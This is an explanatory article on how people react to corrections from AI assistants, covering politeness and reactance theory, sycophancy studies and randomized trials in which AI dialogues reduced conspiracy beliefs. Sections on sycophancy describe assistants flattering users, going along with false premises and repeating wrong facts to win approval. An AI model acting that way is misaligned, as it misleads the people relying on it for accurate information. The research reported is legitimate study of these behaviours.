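# How Users Receive Corrections from AI: Tone, Timing, Framing and Results

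## What counts as a correction and how its reception is measured

Users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes make requests that rest on a mistake. A correction is a message telling a user that a belief they hold or an instruction they gave is mistaken. Psychologists and linguists studied how people receive corrections from one another long before AI assistants existed, and researchers on AI have borrowed many of their ideas and methods.

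A manager might ask an assistant to draft an email telling staff that antibiotics cure flu. This is false because antibiotics act on bacteria and a virus causes flu, and anyone who believes the email may seek antibiotics that won't help them.

The assistant can correct the claim bluntly ("Antibiotics do not cure flu") or suggest that the manager double-check the medical part. It can raise the problem before writing anything, in a bracketed note inside the draft, or below the finished email, which the manager may already have copied. It can also write the email as requested, decline to write it, or write a corrected version telling staff that antibiotics will not help.

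*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops a vocabulary for choices like these by coding how 16 AI models answered 200 harmful requests. It distinguishes full compliance from partial compliance and non-compliance, outright refusals from ones the reader has to infer, and alternatives the model only offers ("I could write you a different email") from ones it carries out. Models often announce one thing and do another, so the paper codes each reply by what it delivers. In the flu example, an assistant can explain that antibiotics do not treat flu and then write the false email anyway. Because the requests were harmful, the frequency of each response is weak evidence about how models handle honest mistakes, but the categories still apply.

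### What the user does with it

Reception is what the user does with a correction. The manager might do any of these:

| Reception | In the case of the email | Where a researcher would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Stops believing that antibiotics cure flu | Confidence in the claim falls |
| Complies without believing | Sends the corrected email, still thinks the old one was right | The email is correct, confidence has not moved |
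| Resents | Feels talked down to | Survey questions about anger, a thumbs-down |
| Ignores | Copies the draft and skips the warning under it | The false email goes out |
| Contests | Answers that antibiotics worked fine last winter | The conversation log |

The rows overlap because a manager can be irritated and persuaded at the same time. People can also comply without believing. Goffman described this in conversation between people in a 1955 essay, reissued in Arabic translation (Goffman, 2019). He called it a "working acceptance", in which people pay lip service to judgements they do not really share.

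A single reply can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. If the assistant replaces the false sentence with a true one without mentioning it, the email sent is accurate and the manager gives the answer a thumbs-up, but still believes that antibiotics cure flu and later repeats the claim. If the assistant bluntly refuses, the manager may learn something, but may also give the answer the lowest rating and type the false email by hand out of spite or haste.

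An approval rating is the user's judgement of an answer or of the assistant's manner, such as a satisfaction score. Follow-through is what the user does after the correction, such as revising the draft or dropping the plan. Pushback is any disagreement by an AI, whether or not it is right or has an effect, so it describes the assistant's behaviour rather than the user's. A count of pushback would include the blunt refusal but not the silent repair, even though only the silent repair reliably kept the false claim out of the email.

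### How to read a before-and-after trial

To find out whether a correction changed people's minds, researchers ask them to rate their confidence in a claim, usually from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The difference between the two ratings is the belief change, which is hard to interpret on its own.

Suppose 200 people believe that antibiotics cure flu. Researchers randomly assign each person either to an assistant that corrects the belief or to a control condition, in which the same assistant chats about holiday plans. Confidence in the belief falls from 80 to 60 in the corrected group and from 80 to 75 in the control group. The correction therefore accounts for 15 of the 20 points. Confidence would have fallen by the other 5 anyway, perhaps because answering the same question twice prompts second thoughts, or because people who happened to give a very high rating the first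 time tend to give a less extreme one the next.

Random assignment makes the subtraction fair. If people had picked their own conversation, those who already had doubts about antibiotics might have been more likely to choose that topic. With a hundred people in each group, chance spreads doubters, doctors' children and stubborn people about evenly across the groups.

A 15-point difference on a 100-point scale cannot be compared directly with a half-point difference on a 7-point scale, so researchers often convert both to Cohen's d, the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score is from the average. If it is 20 points on the 100-point scale, d is 15/20, or 0.75. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

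In *Polite But Boring*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something unwise, such as eat fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and to tell a chatbot about it. Depending on the group, the chatbot flatly told them what not to do, politely suggested an alternative, or seemed to let its disapproval slip out by accident. The participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether the message had made them angry, irritated, annoyed or aggravated. The average was 2.45 after the flat message (standard deviation 1.12) and 1.73 after the polite one (0.92). Dividing the difference of 0.72 by the pooled standard deviation of about 1.02 gives the reported d of 0.70.

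That is a medium-to-large effect, but on a scale where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 4 is the midpoint, both groups on average disagreed that they were angry. The polite group disagreed more strongly. Because d measures only how far apart two groups are, readers need the raw averages to see where each group falls on the scale. The experiment also didn't measure anger beforehand, so the comparison relies entirely on random assignment.

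An average also doesn't show how the change was spread across the group, which matters for the manager's staff. A drop of 15 points could mean that everyone became slightly less sure about antibiotics, or that a quarter of the group gave up most of the belief while the rest didn't change their minds.

### Face, and the option of saying nothing

The standard explanation for why someone might be angry at a sentence about flu comes from linguistics. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) tried to explain why speakers of unrelated languages build polite sentences in such similar ways. They started from Goffman's notion of face, which is close to the English sense of "losing face", and divided it into two kinds. eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, a set of teaching materials, quotes their definitions. Positive face is the want that one's wants "be desirable to at least some others",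 which covers being liked and agreed with. Negative face is the want that one's actions "be unimpeded by others".

A face threat is damage to either want. Brown and Levinson list contradiction and criticism as threats to the hearer's positive face, and advice, reminders and warnings as threats to negative face. Correcting the flu email usually threatens both, because "that's false" makes the manager look ignorant and "don't send it" interferes with a decision that was the manager's to make.

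Brown and Levinson also sorted the ways of going about it. Applied to the email, they run from bluntest to softest roughly like this:

- Baldly: "Antibiotics do not cure flu. Take that line out."
- With positive politeness, which flatters or befriends: "Great idea to write to everyone before winter. Let's fix one thing: antibiotics don't work on flu."
- With negative politeness, which apologises for intruding: "It's your email, and sorry to interrupt, but antibiotics don't work on flu."
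- Off record, by hint: "Some readers may have questions about the antibiotics line."
- Not at all.

Labels like these describe what a speaker tries to do, and listeners may hear something else. Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, object that Brown and Levinson's tradition describes how speakers soften face threats, not politeness itself. They argue that the people in a conversation settle what is polite between them, and that an analyst should not predict it. In an experiment, some participants may therefore find a correction condescending even though the researchers labeled it "polite".

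AI researchers have worried most about assistants that say nothing when the user is wrong. They call an assistant that does this too readily sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. The word entered the field through a thought experiment in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021), which compared training an AI to hiring under difficult conditions. In the retelling in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an eight-year-old heir chooses adults to run the family company. Some applicants are sycophants, who want to make the child happy in the short run even if it harms the child in the long run.

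In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the idea testable, defining sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one test, they took 15 famous poems that each assistant could match to the right poet, credited them to the wrong poets, and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently repeated the wrong name without comment. As in the flu email example, they had the right answer available and did not use it. The test used 2023 models, so it is more useful for its design than as evidence of how assistants behave now.

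Many requests for advice have no right answer, so *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) redefines sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, in Brown and Levinson's sense. By this definition, an assistant can be sycophantic without stating anything false if it accepts a bad premise. Across the eight models studied, answers to personal questions went along with the asker's framing 90% of the time, compared with 60% for answers written by people. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes adopting a user's position from praising the user, so an assistant that admires the manager's initiative and then says the flu claim is false has flattered the manager without agreeing with the claim.

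Approval ratings matter beyond customer service because companies train assistants partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was one of the better predictors of which answer people preferred, though people also favoured truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies that result. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Users sometimes reward flattery, so a high rating for the flu email is weak evidence that anyone's belief about antibiotics improved.

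### Reactance, and two predictions about softness

The other theory behind this research is reactance theory, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. According to the theory, when something threatens people's freedom to act or think as they choose, they enter a state called reactance, which pushes them to win that freedom back. In research on messages, reactance shows up as anger and resistance.

Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, tested this with a before-and-after trial. Students at Duke University rated their agreement with statements on 31-point scales and learned that they would have to write essays on some of them. Each then received a note, supposedly from a partner, about which side to argue on government aid to church schools. The control group's note was considerate: "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you."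 The other students' note said "I've decided we will both agree with this", or "disagree" if that was the student's own view. Some of these other students expected one such note and some expected five.

The notes always told students to argue the side they already favoured. Even so, students who expected five blunt notes moved an average of 4.17 points away from their own opinion, while the control group moved 1.37 points further towards it. Students who expected only one blunt note moved 0.27 points away, which was not statistically significantly different from the control group.

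Two details are relevant to corrections from AI. The students had no choice about the essay, so they complied outwardly while their private beliefs moved in the opposite direction. The groups also did not differ significantly in how likeable or competent they found the note's sender, so an approval rating would not have shown the effect.

Nobody in the experiment was wrong about a fact, and the notes gave orders without reasons, so the results are weak evidence that a blunt assistant will make people believe more strongly in antibiotics. Sensenig and Brehm expected reactance to weaken persuasion more often than reverse it, especially when the message contains good information, its source seems expert or the person cares little about the issue. The last condition probably applies to a manager with no great attachment to antibiotics. There is a separate dispute over whether corrections ever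 leave people more convinced of a falsehood, which is called the backfire effect.

Face and reactance together predict that a gentle correction will meet less resistance, because it hurts the manager's pride less and leaves the decision in the manager's hands. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more likely to take another person's advice when it was more polite.

The same linguistics also supports the opposite prediction, that softening a correction hides it. The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a chart of Brown and Levinson's strategies, describes going off record as ambiguous, so that the speaker "cannot be held to a particular intent". This protects the speaker, but a manager who reads that some people "may have questions about the antibiotics line" can reasonably take it as a remark about tone and send the message unchanged, which is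 a problem for staff with flu.

These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because a correction can be soft without being vague. "It's your email, and sorry to interrupt, but antibiotics don't work on flu" is soft but leaves no doubt about the facts. Even a hint can become clear through habit, and eLanguages notes that some indirect phrases are so conventional that everyone understands them. The danger is wording that softens the claim itself. An experiment can detect this problem only by asking people afterwards what the assistant told them was wrong, as well as how the message made them feel.

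## Trials in which AI dialogues reduced false beliefs

The best-known trials of AI correction concern conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. Psychologists have often treated belief in these theories as the standard example of a belief that resists evidence. According to one influential account, people believe them because doing so meets a need, such as the need to feel in control or special, so contrary facts will not change their minds.

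Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts at correction had failed simply because they didn't address each believer's own reasons. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and two people can believe the same theory on different grounds. A leaflet that explains why the flag ripples in footage of the Moon landing doesn't address the doubts of someone who is suspicious of the shadows. A language model can draw on enough material to answer both people, so the researchers had one argue against the specific reasons each believer gave.

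### The 2024 experiments, step by step

The participants were American adults who take online surveys for money. The researchers told them openly that they would be talking to an AI. A session went like this:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory that they found credible, in their own words, and then set out the evidence or events that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the answer into one sentence. That sentence is the focal belief, the particular belief that the AI goes on to argue about.
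3. The participant rated their confidence in the sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).
4. The survey software randomly chose who would have a debunking dialogue, in which an AI argues against a false belief using evidence. The rest formed the control condition and talked to the same AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs.
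5. Three rounds of conversation followed, lasting 8.4 minutes on average. In the debunking dialogue the model already had the participant's reasons and rating, plus an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them. Its messages often ran to hundreds of words.
6. The participant rated the same sentence again. In Study 1, the researchers also asked 10 days and two months later.

The analysis covered only people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above. After a correction to the data in September 2026, this group included 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. The main difference between the studies was that Study 1 opened with a questionnaire about 15 famous theories. Study 2 left it out in case it had led people to report more conspiracy beliefs than they otherwise would have.

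In Study 1, confidence in the focal belief fell 16.8 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the unrelated chat. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 13.8 to 19.7 points. In Study 2 the difference was 12.3 points. Participants in the debunking dialogues lost 21% of their starting confidence in Study 1 and 19% in Study 2, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. The article's headline figure of about 20% refers to the percentage drop in the debunking groups.

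Someone whose belief falls by a fifth, from 80 to 64, still leans towards the theory. In Study 1, 27.4% of participants who had the debunking dialogue finished below the scale's midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Nearly three quarters of the dialogue group still rated their theory at 50 or higher.

The values of Cohen's d, 1.15 and 0.79, are far larger than the average of 0.16 that an earlier review found across 273 results on a closely related measure, but the comparison exaggerates the AI's advantage. Much of the earlier work tested something else, such as the effect of arguing against a theory to randomly chosen people who may never have believed it. Including only people who answer between 50 and 100 also narrows the spread of scores, which raises d, so the difference in points is the safer number to remember. Dividing the 16.8-point difference by 1.15 implies a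 spread of less than 15 points.

The AI wrote the sentence that people rated, so they may have been rejecting only its particular wording. In Study 1, 303 people had a focal belief that closely resembled one of the 15 theories in the opening questionnaire, and they rated that theory in its standard wording before and after. Those ratings also fell, by 12 points more than in the control group.

### Other beliefs, intentions and the AI's accuracy

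The conversation also had a small effect on theories that had not been discussed. Average belief in the 15 famous theories fell by 3.05 points after the debunking dialogue and rose by 1.64 in the control group. Among theories that a participant had believed beforehand, belief fell by 9.39 points, compared with 3.32 in the control group. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because ratings that start high tend to be lower when measured again. The groups still differed by about 5 points two months later.

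In Study 2, people who had argued with the AI said they were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest supporting the theory, though few people had wanted to in the first place. The researchers did not check whether anyone unfollowed an account, so these answers are weak evidence of what people actually did.

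A persuasive AI is a good corrector only if its facts are right. The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 claims from example conversations on 11 kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. This is reassuring, but 128 claims is a small sample of what the model wrote across more than a thousand conversations. Even if the claims had been drawn at random, finding none false would be compatible with an actual error rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, a conversation with a dozen claims would fairly often contain a false one.

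About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The AI did not significantly reduce belief in these, but the group was so small that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise.

### The correction to the paper itself

In February 2026 the article won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. In June the journal attached an expression of concern to the article, a warning that editors issue while they look into a problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* described two faults that the researchers had found after learning that some of their numbers were hard to reproduce. The screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis, and an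 error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset.

The authors' version of the article contains an inconsistency of this kind. The authors report that 1,190 people began Study 1 and that they analysed 774, but subtracting every exclusion they list leaves 753.

On 29 September 2026 the authors replaced the files in the article's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The main changes are these:

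| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, after screening | 774 | 748 |
| Study 2, after screening | 1,416 (by subtraction) | 1,346 |
| Total in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 with ratings both before and after |
| Fall in belief | about 20% | about 20% |

The corrected analysis of protest intentions also uses only the second of Study 2's two survey waves, so it includes fewer people than the original.

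The more detailed estimates, including the 16.8 and 12.3 points, come from the original article. The authors told *Science* that their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. That is believable, since the number of participants left after screening fell by only about 4%. Costello went further in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (2026), saying that none of the findings or conclusions would change. *Science* was checking the new analysis itself when it issued the warning, and it does not appear to have published a final decision by early December 2026. For now, the assurance that the results hold comes from the authors, who made the mistake, though they have made the corrected data public.

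### Theories only a few days old

A model can draw on decades of rebuttals to conspiracy theories about the Moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the method on theories too new to have any. They ran one trial in July 2024, starting three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and another in September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The analysis covered 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attempt on Trump and 1,042 with such views about Kirk's death.

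The AI was Google's Gemini, in versions whose training had ended before the events, so the researchers gave it a briefing of confirmed facts, rumours that reporters had disproved, and open questions. Half of the participants had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds, a quarter debated cats and dogs with the AI, and a quarter read a sheet of 15 fact-checked points about the event, with citations to news organisations.

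The table gives the effect of the debunking dialogue in points on a 0–100 scale. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| What people rated | Trump, against unrelated chat | Trump, against fact sheet | Kirk, against unrelated chat | Kirk, against fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| "There is a cover-up or conspiracy" | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
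| Hidden or undisclosed factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

People who read the fact sheet ended only about a point less confident in their own theory than people who had chatted about pets. Governments and newspapers usually publish such lists of accurate facts after an event like this.

In the Trump trial, the AI had fewer facts to cite because investigators knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. A smaller share of its sentences used facts and reasoning than in dialogues about old theories, and a larger share urged caution while so little was known, asked the participant questions or recommended credible sources. People became less sure of a plot but no surer of the official account, which is reasonable when there hardly is one. In the Kirk trial, where more had come out, the AI argued much as it did about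 old theories, and trust in the official explanation rose. However, it made the bad mistake of telling people in 34 conversations that nobody had murdered Kirk. The researchers kept those conversations in the analysis, and leaving them out made no substantive difference to the immediate effects.

Seven points is roughly half the reduction in the 2024 experiments, but thin evidence may not be the only reason. These trials also included people whose answers the classifier marked "maybe" conspiratorial. In the Trump trial, these people put the chance of a cover-up at 48.5 on average, so they had less confidence to lose than the committed believers in the 2024 experiments. The researchers also counted everyone who quit midway as unchanged, which lowers the average change.

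### How long the change lasted

In Study 1 of the 2024 article, the reduction in belief lasted for two months, although beliefs changed in a laboratory often drift back within days. Average confidence in the focal belief two months after the conversation differed by 0.03 points from its level immediately afterwards, and the confidence interval makes a rebound of more than about 2.3 points unlikely. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the groups still differed by 12.7 points.

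This is strong evidence that the effect lasts, but it comes from a single experiment. It also counts against the common suspicion that participants in such trials guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. Someone might do that five minutes after being told they are wrong, but would have to remember to keep it up for two months.

In the follow-ups to the trials on new theories, the researchers asked about later events because they wanted to find out whether arguing about one event makes people less suspicious of the next. So nobody knows whether the 7-point falls lasted.

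Debunking dialogues about the attempt on Trump seemed to reduce conspiracy thinking about a later incident. Two months after the attempt, a second gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, and 270 of the original believers answered new questions. Those who had had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth, and also of thinking that it would stay hidden from most people. The researchers had not registered a plan for the original trial in advance, so readers cannot rule out that they chose the most favourable comparison afterwards.

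The researchers did register a plan for the Kirk follow-up, and its main result was null. The follow-up measured beliefs about a shooting and arson attack at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan, which happened about two and a half weeks after Kirk's death. The analysis compared the 872 people who came back by the group they had started in, whether or not they had finished the conversation (intention to treat). Those assigned to the debunking dialogue scored 0.46 points lower on conspiracy beliefs about the church attack, with an interval from 3.30 points lower to 2.37 higher. They also scored 3.33 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as that small hidden groups control world politics. That difference was barely significant, and it shrank to 2.34 points and lost significance when the researchers adjusted for who had come back.

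A further analysis in the registered plan looked more encouraging. People whose views about Kirk's death had shifted most tended to be less conspiratorial a month later, equivalent to 12% of the change carrying over to beliefs about the church attack and 19% to general conspiracy beliefs. But the size of each person's shift wasn't randomly assigned, and people who give way easily in an argument may also be slower to suspect the next plot. The researchers call the result only suggestive, and the comparison between the randomly assigned groups deserves more weight.

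### Who took part, and who left

Participants in a randomized trial can still differ from the public. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a later pair of experiments with the same method, reports in full how its sample shrank. Of the 3,988 people who entered the first experiment, 1,290 were included in the analysis. Most of the others were rightly excluded because they had not described a conspiracy belief. But 297 failed an attention check, and the second experiment excluded 483 people for using a phone. A screening question also removed anyone whose writing was incoherent or careless. The remaining participants were believers willing to type out their reasons at a computer in decent English.

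People's attitude to AI probably matters as well. In the 2024 experiments, those who trusted generative AI more changed their minds more. Belief still fell by an estimated 7 to 14 points among those who trusted it least, but even they had agreed to take a survey about AI. The researchers think it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

People can also respond to a correction by quitting. In the trial after the assassination attempt on Trump, 32 people quit during the debunking dialogue, 3 quit the chat about cats and dogs, and nobody quit the fact sheet. Twice as many people had started the debunking dialogue as either alternative, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. If the angriest people left, the results from those who stayed would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The researchers tested this with Lee bounds,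 a method that discards the most extreme results from the group that lost fewer people until both groups have lost the same share. Even in the worst case, the debunking dialogue reduced people's belief in their own theories compared with the unrelated chat, but its advantage over the fact sheet was no longer certain.

The same pattern was much weaker in the Kirk trial, where 28 people quit the debunking dialogue, 12 quit the unrelated chat and 3 quit the fact sheet. Given the group sizes, the dropout rates for the two chats were nearly the same, which looks more like boredom with a long chat than anger at being contradicted. All the significant effects held in the worst-case analysis.

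DebunkBot, a public website where the original team lets anyone argue with the AI, gives some idea of what happens when people aren't paid to take part. Dollman (2025) analysed its data in *Debunkbot Analysis*, with the team's permission. Most visitors left without finishing a conversation. Of those whose answers Dollman could analyse, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain.

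The site has no control group, so these percentages can't be compared with the trial results. The 17% might include people who believed more strongly because the AI annoyed them, but also people who were joking or careless with the slider. The most common pattern, at 9%, was to start and finish at 100. Another 6% started and finished at 0, so they had never believed the theory they typed in. The visitors were also unusual for a site aimed at conspiracy believers, since 68% leaned Democratic and more had doctorates than had only a high school diploma.

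Dollman also tested the bot on the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, and found it "a little too faux-friendly". It opened each message with a compliment and gave long, noncommittal answers. Dollman got the best reply only after asking for the most damaging piece of evidence against the theory. Dollman guessed that committed believers would find the tone patronising, but admitted being very unsure. At least one participant in the 2024 experiments reacted differently, telling the AI it was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

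Unlike most users of an assistant, paid participants and curious visitors to DebunkBot came to discuss the belief. A manager who asks an assistant for an email about flu has not asked for three rounds of argument about antibiotics and might not read past the first paragraph.

### Replications

Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on nearly all of these trials and have repeated the result many times. In a supplementary experiment for the 2024 article, which used Lucid, a survey company whose respondents pay less attention, belief fell 11 points relative to control. The second experiment in *Just the Facts* used GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and again included a control conversation. The effect persisted, and Costello and colleagues attribute it mainly to the factual arguments. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions in belief among 1,802 Republicans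 who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election.

The effect has appeared in many samples and with models from two companies, so it is very unlikely to be a fluke. Repetition by the same team is less likely to reveal a mistake that the trials share, because they use the same procedure and much the same analysis. The faults in the 2024 data were in the screening and the code, where a shared mistake could go unnoticed.

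Independent work is scarcer. A University of Maryland thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, used the same three-round format with 25 adults, of whom 15 discussed election fraud and 10 discussed the best musical genre. A trial that small is likely to detect an effect only if d is at least about 1.2, which is larger than any effect in the 2024 article. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested prebunking, which prepares people for false claims in advance, with 5,432 registered voters around the 2024 US election. Their trial therefore does not replicate those in which the AI argues against a belief the person has just stated.

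The most direct support comes from Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who had commented on the original article for the *New York Times*. After the expression of concern, he told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. Retraction Watch does not report the experiments' sample sizes or effect sizes, so they are stronger evidence that the effect exists than that it is as large as 12 or 17 points.

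## Experiments that removed parts of the dialogue one at a time

Several features of a debunking dialogue besides its facts might explain why belief fell in the 2024 trial. The messages are long and polite, they come from a computer that people may regard as impartial, and participants can object and get an answer. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed these features one at a time to find out which ones the effect depended on.

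Study 1 used GPT-4 with 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and compared the original dialogue with seven altered versions. Study 2 used GPT-5.2 with 903 believers, and compared the dialogue with a single written message and with an unrelated conversation.

### The rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that people changed their minds because the AI gave them relevant evidence. To test this, the researchers included a No Facts condition, in which they told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. If evidence matters, belief should fall much less in this condition.

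Participants might instead have deferred to the AI because of how they saw it. The usual instructions encouraged this by describing it as "neutral and non-judgmental". In the Overt condition, the instructions also warned participants that the AI would try to convince them that their belief was false.

The conversation itself could also be responsible, since a friendly exchange might make people less guarded and hundreds of words of rebuttal might wear them down. In the Adversarial condition, participants read that they would debate the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other. In the Just-the-Facts condition, the researchers told the AI to describe the evidence rather than persuade, and in the Concise condition they told it to keep its messages as short as possible.

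The last possibility is that the fall came from how the researchers measured belief. Participants wrote about their evidence just before the first rating, which may have affected that rating. The sentence they rated also often included that evidence, so someone who learned that a rod held up the flag on the Moon might lower the rating but still think the landing was fake. The researchers therefore asked for the rating before the evidence in the Belief-First condition, and kept the evidence out of the sentence in the Abstracted Summary condition.

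| Condition in Study 1 | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Concise | Told the AI to be brief | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Overt | Told participants that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Adversarial | Told participants that they would debate the AI | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
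| Abstracted Summary | Left participants' evidence out of the rated sentence | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Belief-First | Asked for the rating before the evidence | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| No Facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

### Removing the facts

Only the No Facts group differed clearly from the baseline group. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the researchers estimated that belief fell 7.2 points less without facts (plausible range 2.8 to 11.4), a difference equal to about two thirds of the baseline group's fall.

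Study 1 had no control group that talked about an unrelated topic, so each fall in the table includes some decline that would have happened anyway. In Study 2, belief in the control group fell by 1.4 points. Subtracting 1.4 from the Study 1 falls leaves about 9.5 points for the baseline and 2.4 for No Facts. These estimates are rough because the two studies had different participants.

The No Facts AI still had to say it thought the theory was false. It relied mostly on stories, analogies and feelings, and made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. It invited one participant, who was certain that the government and drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer, to think about hard-working doctors and nurses. That person's rating stayed at 100. With another participant, who blamed 5G for Covid-19, it used the analogy of hearing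 a new song and then noticing it everywhere, and that person's rating fell from 75 to 20.

The instruction removed facts, sources, logic and alternative explanations all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. The instruction also made the AI evasive. When participants explained their reactions, 24% of the No Facts group complained that the AI had strayed off topic or answered superficially, compared with 4% of the others. People who raise a specific point and get a parable in reply may be annoyed, in addition to lacking evidence.

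However, the AI did not fully follow the instruction. It asked someone who believed in an ancient ruling group to consider how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, which is a good argument against large conspiracies. That person's belief fell from 75 to 50. If such arguments appeared in many conversations, the experiment underestimates how much reasoning matters.

The explanation based on evidence also depends on the evidence having supported the AI's position. A language model with web search judged 70% of the beliefs in Study 1 false or mostly false and 7.5% plausible or mostly true, but the AI argued against all of them. Among people with false or mostly false beliefs, belief fell by an average of 13.4 points in the baseline condition and 2.9 in No Facts. A wider gap for these beliefs would be expected if evidence causes most of the effect, since there is more evidence against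 a false theory.

### What the other conditions can rule out

The other six versions worked about as well as the original, but each comparison was imprecise. Study 1 had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.8 to 6.8 points, depending on the condition, which is 53–63% of the baseline fall. If warning people about the AI's purpose had reduced the effect by a quarter, the experiment would probably have missed it.

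A later analysis of the same data found that each version had at least a 97% probability of keeping at least half the baseline effect. On average, the six versions reduced belief by 0.6 points more than the baseline, with an interval from 2.1 points less to 3.3 points more. Features like these therefore probably don't matter much on average, but the average could hide one change that helped and another that hurt.

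The Just-the-Facts and Concise conditions are the most informative about friendliness. In both, the AI kept most of its evidence but did much less rapport-building, such as validating the participant or looking for shared values. Belief fell at least as much as in the baseline. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a more direct assistant, though even the concise AI averaged 588 words over three messages, compared with 1,226 in the baseline.

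The Adversarial condition is weaker evidence about tone than its name suggests. The AI had the same instructions as in the baseline, so it wrote just as politely. The researchers changed only what participants expected, and participants still read that their debating opponent was "neutral and non-judgmental". The result suggests people can expect an argument without becoming much more resistant to it. Testing how they react to rudeness would require experiments that vary the AI's wording.

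The Overt condition has the same weakness, because it announced the AI's goal without removing the assurance of neutrality. A stronger attack on the AI's credibility did reduce its influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party and saw a photograph of Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, with one of that party's politicians.

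Among people who saw this warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 points among those who didn't see it. The warning reduced the AI's effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Those who saw it also wrote more and argued more, so the smaller effect wasn't simply due to inattention.

A difference of 28% is much smaller than Study 1 could reliably detect, so the two results are compatible. People may also object less to an AI meant to change their opinion than to one they suspect of slanting the facts. However, the AI does not need to be recognisable as an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference when they described it as a human expert.

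### One message instead of a conversation

Study 2 tested whether people needed a conversation. In the single-message condition, the AI replied once to the participant's stated reasons, and the exchange ended.

| Study 2 | Dialogue | Single message | Unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 336 | 364 | 203 |
| Fall in belief (points) | 14.6 | 11.8 | 1.4 |
| Moved from above 50 to below it | 23.1% | 16.8% | 1.5% |
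| Quit before the final rating | 5.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

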